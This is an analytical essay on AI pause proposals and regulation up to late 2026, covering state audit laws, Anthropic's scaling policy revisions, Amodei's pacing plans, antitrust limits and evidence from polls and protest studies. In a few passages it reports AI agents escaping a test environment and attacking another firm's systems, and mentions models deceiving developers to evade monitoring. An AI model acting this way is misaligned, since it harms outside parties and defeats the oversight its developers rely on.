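Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see inside the models and the training process, check how the company allocates its computing power, read internal records and interview staff. They define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The second requires more access and relies less on the company's statements, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor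 the fourth is feasible yet. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that test or certify products and could gain from mandatory audits, but they are frank about how little today's audits can prove.

The Illinois text gives auditors access to all "reasonably necessary" materials, including unredacted documents, though the company may make auditors read them on its premises and restrict their notes. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the audit's result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues suggest a separate body to supervise auditors and, if necessary, revoke their accreditation. A bill described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* would make AI auditors enrol with the state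 before carrying out any audit that state law requires.

The company also decides what to remove from the report to protect its trade secrets, its security or the public. According to DLA Piper, the state receives the redacted version. SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general see the full report on request. Redactions are easy to justify in the public copy, which a hacker could read, but much harder in the copy for officials who enforce the law.

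An annual audit also becomes outdated quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They propose reviewing matters that change slowly, such as who has the authority to block a release, at regular intervals, and adding checks after each major release or serious incident. Illinois's annual schedule suits the regular reviews but not these additional checks.

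### Effects by December 2026

None of these rules appears to have stopped or delayed a frontier model by December 2026. California's SB 53 gives nobody the power to do so, and the New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect yet. The Commission has had that power for only four months, and a company might change a model after a private warning without the public hearing of it. Italy's data protection authority did interrupt an AI service in spring 2023, but under privacy law. It ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about a month.

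There is little public evidence that the rules have changed what companies do. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. A company that already describes its risk assessments in a system card, the document developers often publish with a new model, can use that card to meet the law's reporting duty. The law probably matters more for developers that published less, and for companies that would otherwise abandon their frameworks if a competitor got ahead.

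The newer duties in SB 53 are harder to assess because much of the resulting information is confidential. Large developers must send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns. Either duty could change a decision inside a company without any public record. The Office of Emergency Services will publish its first anonymised summary of incidents no earlier than January 2027, and New York's office will follow a year later.

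The incident rules had an early test in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked into other firms. SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report this. A "critical safety incident" generally requires death, bodily injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 was broader and included any loss of control that damaged property rights, which would more plausibly have covered a break-in at another company.

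New York and Illinois copied the narrower definition of a reportable incident. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that both states give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. But these deadlines apply only to incidents that meet the definition, so from January 2027 a developer could still have no duty in any of the three states to report a break-in that falls outside it.

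## Rules and plans that contain a condition for stopping

The state laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to report what they learn about their models, but do not require them to stop, whatever they find. A stopping condition is a clause that specifies which findings require a developer to stop and what allows it to resume. It connects the two strategies because a pause needs a standard for deciding when to end it, and a standard that a model can fail implies a pause for any model that fails it.

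Six months after the pause letter, Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, told The Guardian (2023) that a "race to the bottom" had kept companies from halting their work. The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous AI pause letter* quotes him as saying in the same interview, "Agreeing on what the safety standards are will naturally cause the pause."

A standard causes a pause only if developers must meet it before they train or release a model, some models would fail it, and someone can enforce the result. The European quality management standard, EN 18286, would stop few models, if any, because a company can meet it by organising its work properly, whatever its model can do. Companies also do not wait while a committee tries to agree on a standard, as the delay to the European standards showed.

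### A worked example

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contains one of the most detailed stopping conditions. In it, the company publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. One example is its rule on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use such a weapon. The policy did not prescribe a single test for this, but a developer might give two groups of volunteers with that background the same planning task, which experts have divided into 100 steps. One group uses the model and the other has only a search engine. The developer might decide in advance that a model fails if it at least doubles the number of steps people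 get right. The model would then fail if the group using it got 60 steps right and the group with the search engine got 25.

Under version 2.2, a model that reached the threshold needed stronger protection against misuse and theft. If Anthropic could not provide this immediately, it had to find adequate interim measures or, failing that, withdraw the model. It also had to pause training any model at least as capable until the required security was in place.

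Anthropic could resume once its safeguards met the policy's standard, even if the model was unchanged and would still fail the volunteer test without them. Filters would block requests for help with weapons, and security measures would make the model harder to steal. Adding such safeguards is much easier than removing knowledge from a capable model.

Anthropic had to apply the stronger safeguards if it could not rule out that a model had reached the threshold, even without proof that the model was dangerous. It applied them to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and because they were ready, it did not have to stop anything. A stopping condition can thus affect a company without halting its work, since a company that knows which safeguards it will need has a strong commercial reason to build them in time.

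A single company's rule doesn't bind its competitors, who may be only months from the same capability. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose a scheme for the whole industry. When a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work and notifies the other developers, who pause related work too. The developers then analyse the capability, put precautions in place, and resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds. The scheme could be voluntary or required by law.

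Both versions depend on good tests. If the testers ask a model the wrong questions, it may pass despite having the dangerous capability. A company under commercial pressure has little reason to look for better questions, which is a good argument for outside testers. But this problem matters less for choosing between a pause and a standard, because a pause that ends when models are safe needs the same tests.

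### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, the month when the six-month pause requested by the pause letter would have ended. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. For a campaigner who wanted a pause, this commitment was narrower than the letter because it covered only one company, but better in that it came from the company itself and specified the conditions for starting and ending the pause.

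Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the company's earlier promise to pause. It has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's (2026) main argument for changing the policy was that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic also thought a company could not achieve some of the safeguards for more dangerous models, such as protection against theft by the best-resourced attackers, without help from governments and the rest of the industry. Its tests had often been ambiguous, and governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped.

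The argument against stopping alone is reasonable, and opponents of a pause had made it for years. But Anthropic already knew about its competitors when it made the promise in September 2023. The promise was valuable because it applied even when keeping it would hurt the company. The new clause removes the duty to pause in a close race, when a company is most likely to cut corners. If every developer adopted the clause, only a developer well ahead of all the others could ever have to stop.

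The argument about ambiguous tests is weaker. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, doubt about a model counted in favour of more safeguards. Ambiguous results therefore made the policy more burdensome to follow, but it was still clear what Anthropic had to do.

Version 3.0 replaces the promise with a safety roadmap, regular risk reports, and outside review of those reports. It also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. These changes give outsiders more to read and criticise, and they are more honest than a promise the company no longer intended to keep, but a bad report does not oblige Anthropic to stop.

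Anthropic has also begun to revise its policy more often. It made four revisions in the 29 months from September 2023 to February 2026, counting version 3.0, and another four by 8 July, when it issued version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A stopping condition only weakly binds a company that can rewrite it at any time, though some revision is sensible when the technology changes so fast.

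California's SB 53 might have changed that, because since January 2026 it has required large developers to follow their own published frameworks. The law and Anthropic's promise to pause were both in force for about eight weeks. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 separate from its policy. He sees this as evidence that companies will prepare one document for the law and another "for real". If so, California probably could not have fined Anthropic for breaking the promise.

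### Who would hold the power to stop

In June 2026, four months after dropping its promise, Anthropic asked for a law that could stop it. Its head, Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws such as SB 53 had been right for their time but were no longer enough. He wanted the US government to regulate frontier models the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft.

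Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would have to test every model above a certain amount of computation for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government licenses and inspects.

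Amodei's position is consistent with version 3.0. If a company fears that stopping alone would only help its rivals, it should prefer a law that also binds them. But until such a law passes, the company has no stopping condition of its own.

The proposal gives officials much power over what may be published, and Amodei wanted safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The libertarian Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* shares this concern. A government could use this power to shut down a model because it dislikes what the model writes. Cato wants shutdowns allowed only when the danger passes a clear threshold, and wants officials to defend them before a judge. It cites a draft bill from Anthropic whose threshold uses the same casualty and damage figures as SB 53.

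A clear threshold would make arbitrary shutdowns harder, but it would also exclude many warning signs, such as a break-in that caused only modest damage. To act on one, officials would have to argue that a similar model could do far worse, which is the sort of judgement Cato wants to limit.

#### Pacing

On 12 September Amodei called for slower AI development in "We Must Pace the Frontier". Employees had already asked governments to prepare for such a slowdown in their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* gives Amodei's two reasons. AI had begun to help build its own successors, which could speed up progress further, and OpenAI's agents had recently carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers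 used the time for safety research.

The plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators permanent, "employee-like access" to check whether it follows the practices it claims to. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Lastly, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. The New Indian Express opinion piece *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels within this last step, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

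The evaluators would check, report and advise. They could not stop a training run, but they are important for any plan that can. The New Indian Express objects that nobody can measure from outside how fast a company's AI is improving itself, because a data centre training a new model looks just like one answering users' questions. Someone with an employee's access can tell the difference.

So far, evaluators have received less access than promised. thezvi praises Anthropic and OpenAI for committing to this step, but writes that neither gives evaluators the full access an employee has, because both have intellectual property to protect. Payment is another problem, as it is for the auditors in Illinois. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years.

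On 30 November, Amodei (2026) gave more detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes how they would work. Companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and the government could block models that fail independent tests. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, and it would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing its models further.

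The waiting period would limit the pace of development, but only the tests and thresholds are stopping conditions. If each generation of models has to help build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six, however quickly AI learns to do the research. The limit therefore has little effect while development is slow and a large effect if it accelerates. But the wait ends after a fixed time whatever anyone has found, much like a six-month pause. The effect of the tests and thresholds will depend on numbers that Amodei's outline leaves to later work.

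thezvi supports most of the outline but doubts that its rules have "teeth". The leading companies already test their models, he writes, and a company that wanted to could write a risk report that satisfies the law and reveals little. He would like Amodei to explain who decides whether a report or a test result is good enough.

Amodei also wants the federal law to be a minimum, so that states could go further and people could still sue companies for harm. A federal law that overrode state laws could abolish rules already in force, including the duties in SB 53 and its successors.

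Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from AI, and he believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This is a stopping condition of a kind, but it has no test and no outside judge. thezvi notes that Amodei does not explain how he would find out that he was wrong. thezvi also asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined, since authoritarian states would then no longer be a reason to oppose one.

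#### The White House accord

The US government chose a much weaker arrangement. On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and concerns internal controls, audits and board oversight.

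Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Companies monitor what their models can do during training and after release, and make sure the models do not break into outside systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

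The accord would have been useful in the summer of 2026, when companies' controls over their agents were inadequate. But it has no common auditor or agreed way of testing, and it doesn't specify which test result should stop a model. A board committee could halt a release, as it could before the accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories promised to meet regularly to develop standards, which could eventually include a stopping condition.

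| Plan | Who could stop a model | What would trigger a halt | What would end it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 2.2 | Anthropic | A model reaches a threshold and the safeguards are not ready | Safeguards that meet the policy's standard | Replaced in February 2026 |
| Anthropic's policy since version 3.0 | Anthropic | The company's judgement of the risk, if it has a significant lead | The company's judgement | In force; company can revise it |
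| Amodei's aviation-style regulator, June | The government | Outside tests show an unacceptable risk in one of four areas | A model that meets the safety standard | Proposal |
| "We Must Pace the Frontier", September | Companies at first, then governments | Limits on progress that companies and governments would agree | Not specified | Evaluators at work in Anthropic; no agreed limits |
| Amodei's five principles, November | The government | A failed test or an unmet safety threshold | Passing the test or meeting the threshold | Outline for a bill |
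| White House accord, September | Companies | None specified | None specified | Signed; voluntary |

None of Amodei's proposals had become law by December. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Representative Casar, whose bill would ban superintelligence, answered the November essay with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, federal legislation had largely stalled because Republicans followed Trump in rejecting it, though the new Democratic majorities might change that. The European Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model is the existing legal power closest to what Amodei wants.

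### Why competitors cannot simply agree to slow down

The companies could in principle carry out much of Amodei's plan without Congress. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed variations of the plan within hours of Amodei's September essay. If they all want to slow down, it may seem strange that they do not simply agree to.

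US antitrust law is one obstacle, because the Sherman Act bars competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. Customers would get better models later and the companies would save the cost of racing each other, which is also what a cartel would want.

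A good motive may not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree on safety measures. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price because it feared that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that the society could not justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies could reply that they would still compete on price and quality and would agree only on safety, but their lawyers could not be sure that this argument would succeed.

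The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some joint research and standard-setting more favourable antitrust treatment, but Holland & Knight considers it partial protection at best. The firm therefore recommends involving the government and possibly passing a new exemption. Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver in September and acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

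The law treats a company that slows down alone differently, because it has made no agreement with anyone. A company can therefore legally slow down by itself, which it says would be pointless, but it takes a legal risk if it arranges for its rivals to slow down too. It may also have to answer to its shareholders, since Holland & Knight lists managers' duties to the company among the other legal problems. Anthropic has had public shareholders since it listed its shares in November 2026.

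A statute would solve most of this problem. If Congress sets the stopping condition, companies that halt are obeying a law and do not need an agreement with one another. Incremental rule-writing could therefore make a collective pause lawful. An open letter cannot, so a joint pause by "all AI labs" may need legislation first.

The American Conservative argues that a government-backed slowdown would still create a cartel, because only large companies could afford to comply with the rules. This is a fair concern about audits and evaluators, whose costs burden small firms more. It is less convincing about limits on the most advanced models, since those would bind the leading companies first and give others time to catch up. Much would depend on whether the limits applied only to companies at the frontier or also to those trying to reach it.

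### The halts of 2026

Companies stopped some of their work in 2026, though none of the plans above required them to. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped the environment meant to contain them during a test of their hacking abilities, and hundreds attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Holland & Knight calls it the first verifiable case of a major AI laboratory losing control of its model in a structured evaluation.

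OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and suspended work on its next model, Astra. Axios reported in August that the training pause had lasted two weeks. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than two months after the attack.

The incident was the obvious trigger for the pause. No law required OpenAI to stop, and SB 53 may not even have required it to report the incident. The employees' letter of late July may have made a pause easier to announce, but it did not ask for one. OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume. Two weeks may have been enough to repair the controls that had failed, but outsiders could not judge this against a criterion set in advance, as a stopping condition would have allowed.

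Anthropic's delay was more deliberate. In November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, reports that training would begin in January. It also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing advanced models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November.

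This delay is harder to trace to one cause. Amodei presented it as a step towards his own proposed rules, so his plan led to it more directly than an incident did. But the plan was partly a response to the attack on Hugging Face, and he published it when a new Congress was about to consider legislation. A company that hopes to influence a law has reason to show that it can operate under one. Even so, Anthropic gave up time in a close race, which it had said in February it would no longer promise to do.

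The US government has also influenced which models companies may release. Cato writes that the White House's use of its own evaluation framework shows how officials with too much discretion will act "arbitrarily and unfairly". The government can block a model this way faster than any committee could. But without a published threshold, a developer cannot know in advance what will get its model blocked, or what it must change to have the block lifted.

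An incident is a persuasive reason to stop because it shows that the danger is real, but it is a poor trigger because the damage comes first. The attack on Hugging Face was serious but limited, and OpenAI could stop, investigate and carry on. With a more capable model, the first clear incident might be much worse. Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months, misaligned agents could create lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is even roughly right, a test that stops a model before release is far more useful than a pause afterwards.

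## Ways a call for a pause can help rule-writing

A failed safety test can stop a model only if the test is binding, and by December 2026 the US Congress had not made any such test binding. Supporters of public calls for a pause argue that these calls make binding rules more likely. A letter may draw attention to AI and push legislators to act. A demand for a halt may also make milder rules look reasonable, or give companies a reason to accept them.

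### Attention

A letter can lead to a law through public opinion if journalists cover the letter, the coverage makes people more worried about AI, and legislators respond to that worry.

The 2023 warnings about AI received press coverage, but *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on communicating AI risk, finds little strong evidence that they increased public interest in regulating AI. The paper rates that year's one-sentence statement on extinction as the most successful of the warnings at capturing media and public attention, though it argues that talking directly about extinction may be a poor way to engage people.

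In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to raise public awareness of such risks, tested whether news coverage changes people's minds about a pause. It asked 300 Americans recruited online whether laboratories should pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, both before and after showing each of them a news item. Support rose from 24% to 39%. Support for a government moratorium if the laboratories did not pause rose from 22% to 35%. After the news items, support for a laboratory pause was highest, at 54%, among people who had seen Stuart Russell on CNN or Gary Marcus on CNBC, both arguing for the pause. It fell among people who had seen a Fox News item.

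These results are weak evidence for a lasting effect. The study had no comparison group, and people who have just watched someone argue for a pause may agree at first but forget about it within days. Each survey had only 50 participants, so the result for any single item could be off by about 14 percentage points. A reader also pointed out that people on the recruitment platform are more liberal and educated than Americans in general.

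A better test would assign messages at random. Mitts and Raviv (2024) designed such a test for a representative US survey in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*. They varied both the content of the message and who delivered it, then measured support for policies regulating AI. This separates the effect of a warning from the effect of the person giving it, whereas an open letter with famous signatories combines the two. However, their messages were about racial bias in decisions, job automation and the social effects of language models, so even a strong effect would not show that a demand to stop development works the same way.

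There is better data on whether public concern reaches legislators, though it predates ChatGPT. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) collected about 4.9 million public Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI from 2017 to 2019, and the 1,477 messages on AI that members of Congress posted in those years. He used keywords to identify messages about innovation and the economy, ethics, and competition with other countries. He then checked whether Congress posted more about AI in weeks when the public did.

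The table shows what happened when the number of public messages rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much that number usually varied. The last column gives the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real link.

| Public messages about | Extra messages from Congress that week | Increase over the weekly average | Probability without a real link |
|---|---|---|---|
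| AI in general | 1.49 | 22% | 0.3% |
| Innovation | 0.46 | 20% | 1.5% |
| Ethics | 0.26 | 13% | 15% |
| International competition | 0.03 | 4% | 73% |

The influence seems to run mostly from the public to Congress, since a similar rise in messages from Congress was associated with only 2% more messages from the public. But Schiff concludes that the public influences Congress only when it discusses AI in general or the economic aspects of AI. Schiff counts safety as part of ethics, so this suggests that supporters of a pause may not influence Congress by getting the public to talk about safety.

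His conclusion is slightly too strong. The estimate for ethics is lower than the one for innovation, but both are imprecise, and the difference could well be due to chance. A safer conclusion is that nobody has yet shown that ethical warnings from the public move Congress. Schiff cautions against reading the results causally, since a news event could have prompted both the public and Congress to post. The estimated effect is also only an extra message or two a week from all of Congress, which is far from passing a law.

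He also found that between 2017 and 2019, ethics rose from almost none of Congress's messages on AI to about half, while its share of public messages grew only from 5–6% to 8%. The people tweeting about AI were probably not the ones who put ethics on the agenda. Perhaps it was the academics and civil society groups who worked on it. An expert letter can reach legislators in the same way, without first changing public opinion. For example, the draft of Sanders's data-centre bill quotes both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement.

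### Support for a pause and for regulation

Whatever caused it, public concern was high by autumn 2026. In a September poll of 2,140 American adults, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority. The second result is little help to a legislator deciding which rules to pass, since hardly anyone would object to human control in the abstract.

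In the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026), nearly seven in ten likely voters in Georgia said the government should do more to regulate AI rather than leave it to the companies. Sixty-one percent of Republicans and 82% of Democrats held this view.

Support for a pause depends heavily on how pollsters describe it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few Americans want to stop AI completely. Most would rather slow it down, though they also think the country needs AI to compete and must develop it faster than China. Yet about two thirds of voters support a bill that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters oppose companies building superintelligence.

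People can hold all these views at once. The sponsors of the Sanders-Casar bill say it would leave most AI on the market, and a temporary pause may sound to many people like a way of slowing down. The poll on the bill appeared only a week after the bill was announced. Few voters can have read the bill by then, so their answers probably depended heavily on how the pollster described it.

The similar figures of 68% for the bill and nearly 70% for regulation come from different questions, one put to voters nationally and the other to voters in one state. In a 2023 survey that asked American adults about both a pause and regulation, an estimated 51% supported a pause on AI research and 25% opposed it, while 70% wanted AI regulated, roughly as the US regulates drugs, and 21% did not. Part of this gap arises because the pause question offered a neutral answer, which a fifth of respondents chose.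 Among those who took a side, 67% favoured a pause and 77% favoured regulation. Regulation is thus easier to win public support for, but a pause also has considerable support.

Message testing gives some idea of why people support rules. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups the firm held on four days in July and August. Conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women used a dial to register their reactions as they listened to scripts on AI risk. The firm's summary includes neither a sponsor nor the number of participants, so it is useful mainly for ideas about what persuades people, not for measuring how many Americans agree.

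Participants backed six measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe:

- government testing of AI systems
- mandatory reports of worrying incidents
- a "kill switch" for use in a crisis
- stricter export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass their own AI safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more local say over data centres

None of these measures is a pause, though a kill switch comes close to the shutdown requirement in California's vetoed SB 1047. Conservatives responded better to specific measures than to "more regulation", which made them think of bureaucracy. A rule-writer who proposes a few concrete duties may therefore win support more easily than a campaigner for a halt or a politician who promises to regulate AI.

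In the first round, Engagious tried to make catastrophic risk believable by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. This worked fairly well with liberals but not with conservatives. For the August round, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face attack, and it reports a sizable persuasive effect. The firm also changed other parts of the script, so the new example may not explain the whole effect. Still, the result suggests that a list of famous signatories may persuade the public less than a clear account of something that went wrong.

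It also shows how little news gets through, since most participants had not heard of the attack before the focus group. An open letter can help by keeping an incident in the news or explaining what it means, and would probably do this best by starting from the incident. In an October poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, while 33% saw a high risk of human extinction.

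### Contrast

A demand for a halt might also help rule-writers by making them look moderate. This would be a positive radical flank effect, in which a movement's radicals increase support for its moderates. For example, a legislator who would normally find mandatory audits excessive might accept them more readily after hearing a proposal to ban the technology.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested the effect in two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total. Each participant read about two campaign groups in turn. The first group had either a moderate or a radical demand and used either moderate or radical tactics, giving four combinations. The second group was moderate, and everyone read the same description of it.

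In the second experiment, on climate change, the moderate demand was to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years, and the radical demand was to end all fossil fuel use within a year. Activists with moderate tactics held peaceful marches and teach-ins, while those with radical tactics damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The first experiment had the same structure but was about animal rights, and the activists with radical tactics poured blood and entrails over meat delivery trucks.

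The table shows average support for the moderate group. The two experiments used different scales, so the columns cannot be compared with each other.

| What the other group was like | Animal rights | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate demand, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical demand, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Moderate demand, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical demand, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

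Radical tactics by one group slightly increased support for the moderate group in these experiments. Overall, they raised support for the moderate climate group from 69.3 to 73.2, about a seventh of a standard deviation, and the effect in the animal rights experiment was about as large. Participants also saw the moderate group as less radical and identified with it more, as one would expect if they were judging it by contrast with the radical group.

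A radical demand, by contrast, had no significant effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment. It made people identify slightly more with the moderates in the animal rights experiment, but not in the larger climate experiment. Simpson and his colleagues suspect that outsiders learn more from what activists do than from their stated aims, which groups often word carefully for the public.

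This seriously limits how well the result applies to the 2023 pause letter. The letter made a radical demand, at least from the companies' point of view, but publishing a text and collecting signatures are very conventional tactics, so it belongs in the second row of the table. Support for the moderate group is slightly higher there than in the first row, but chance could easily produce differences this small, because each combination had only about 280 participants in one experiment and 410 in the other.

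The letter's organisers may even lose much of their own support by politely demanding something extreme, while doing little for their more moderate allies. In the animal rights experiment, a radical demand cut support for the group that made it from 4.46 to 2.53. Radical tactics cut support by about half as much, from 3.94 to 2.99.

However, a call for a pause may not be extreme enough to make other demands look moderate by comparison. Pausing AI had majority support in several polls and is a much more popular idea than ending all consumption of animal products. The call might still have this effect on officials and company lawyers, many of whom regard a halt as extreme, but neither experiment was about them.

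Very few campaigners for an AI pause use tactics like those in the experiments. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes one exception, in which OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat allegedly made by an activist who was said to be a senior member of the group Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI, a larger campaign for a halt, condemned violence.

#### Evidence from outside the laboratory

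*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) tests for the effect in a real campaign. In November 2022, activists from Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. According to an early write-up by Social Change Lab, a research group whose staff worked on the study, the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,741 people just before the protests and 1,415 of them again afterwards.

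People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organisation. Support for the group across the whole sample rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. Big Issue also reports Social Change Lab's claim that people exposed to the protests were more likely to volunteer, donate or contact their MP. Contacting an MP matters most for rule-writing because it puts direct pressure on a legislator.

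The rise in support cannot all be due to the protests. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. Multiplying the two gives about 0.02 points, a third of the 0.06-point rise in support. The UN climate summit that opened the day before the protests began is an obvious possible explanation for the rest.

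The link could also be misleading, since the study had no group that missed the protests. People who followed the news closely that fortnight may have learned more about both organisations. Social Change Lab replies that following the news closely should also have increased support for climate policies, but greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with more support for them. That reply is reasonable, though people can read about campaign groups without changing their opinion of a policy such as a carbon tax.

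A standards committee or a legislator needs people to support a rule, and neither study found that radicals increased support for policies. The studies did find that radicals benefited moderate organisations, which might help if those organisations then lobby for the rule.

The largest experiment, reported in the preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, found no benefit from extreme protest. Its 8,001 participants in France, almost twice as many as in the Simpson and Ostarek samples combined, read about protests ranging from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure. The more extreme the protest, the less people supported the activists and climate policies, and a more moderate group did not benefit. Smaller experiments described in Anthropocene Magazine's *the backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) also found that extreme tactics alienated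 people from the activists, but detected no damage to the wider movement.

Moderates' behaviour may help explain the mixed results. In an experiment with 1,407 Austrians, *They're going too far* found that moderate climate activists gained public support by distancing themselves from radicals. Some politicians working on AI have done something similar, such as the members of the European Parliament who criticised the 2023 letter while using it to argue for new rules. If contrast helps AI rule-writers, it probably helps those who explain how their own proposal differs from a pause.

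### Bargaining and division of labour

A call for a pause could help even if it doesn't change anyone's opinion of the moderates, because a company may accept a rule it dislikes to avoid one it dislikes more. Holly Elmore, a campaigner for an indefinite global pause, made this case in the Effective Altruism Forum's 2023 debate. She distinguished an "inside game" of working within institutions from an "outside game" of putting pressure on them. In her view, people worried about AI had concentrated almost entirely on the inside game.

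Elmore's model is the animal welfare movement. Some groups negotiate with meat producers over living conditions, while others protest or break into farms at night to film the animals. Producers are more willing to promise better conditions when refusing would bring more bad publicity. Elmore expected AI companies to respond the same way. For example, organisations that test models depend on companies for access and worry about losing it. If the public demanded a halt, companies might ask for outside tests to reassure their critics.

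She also argued that calling for a pause changes the starting point of the debate. If the default is to stop development, companies have to prove that AI is safe, rather than supporters of a rule having to prove that it is dangerous. A licensing system then looks like a way to let companies proceed, whereas it would look like an obstacle if nobody had proposed a halt.

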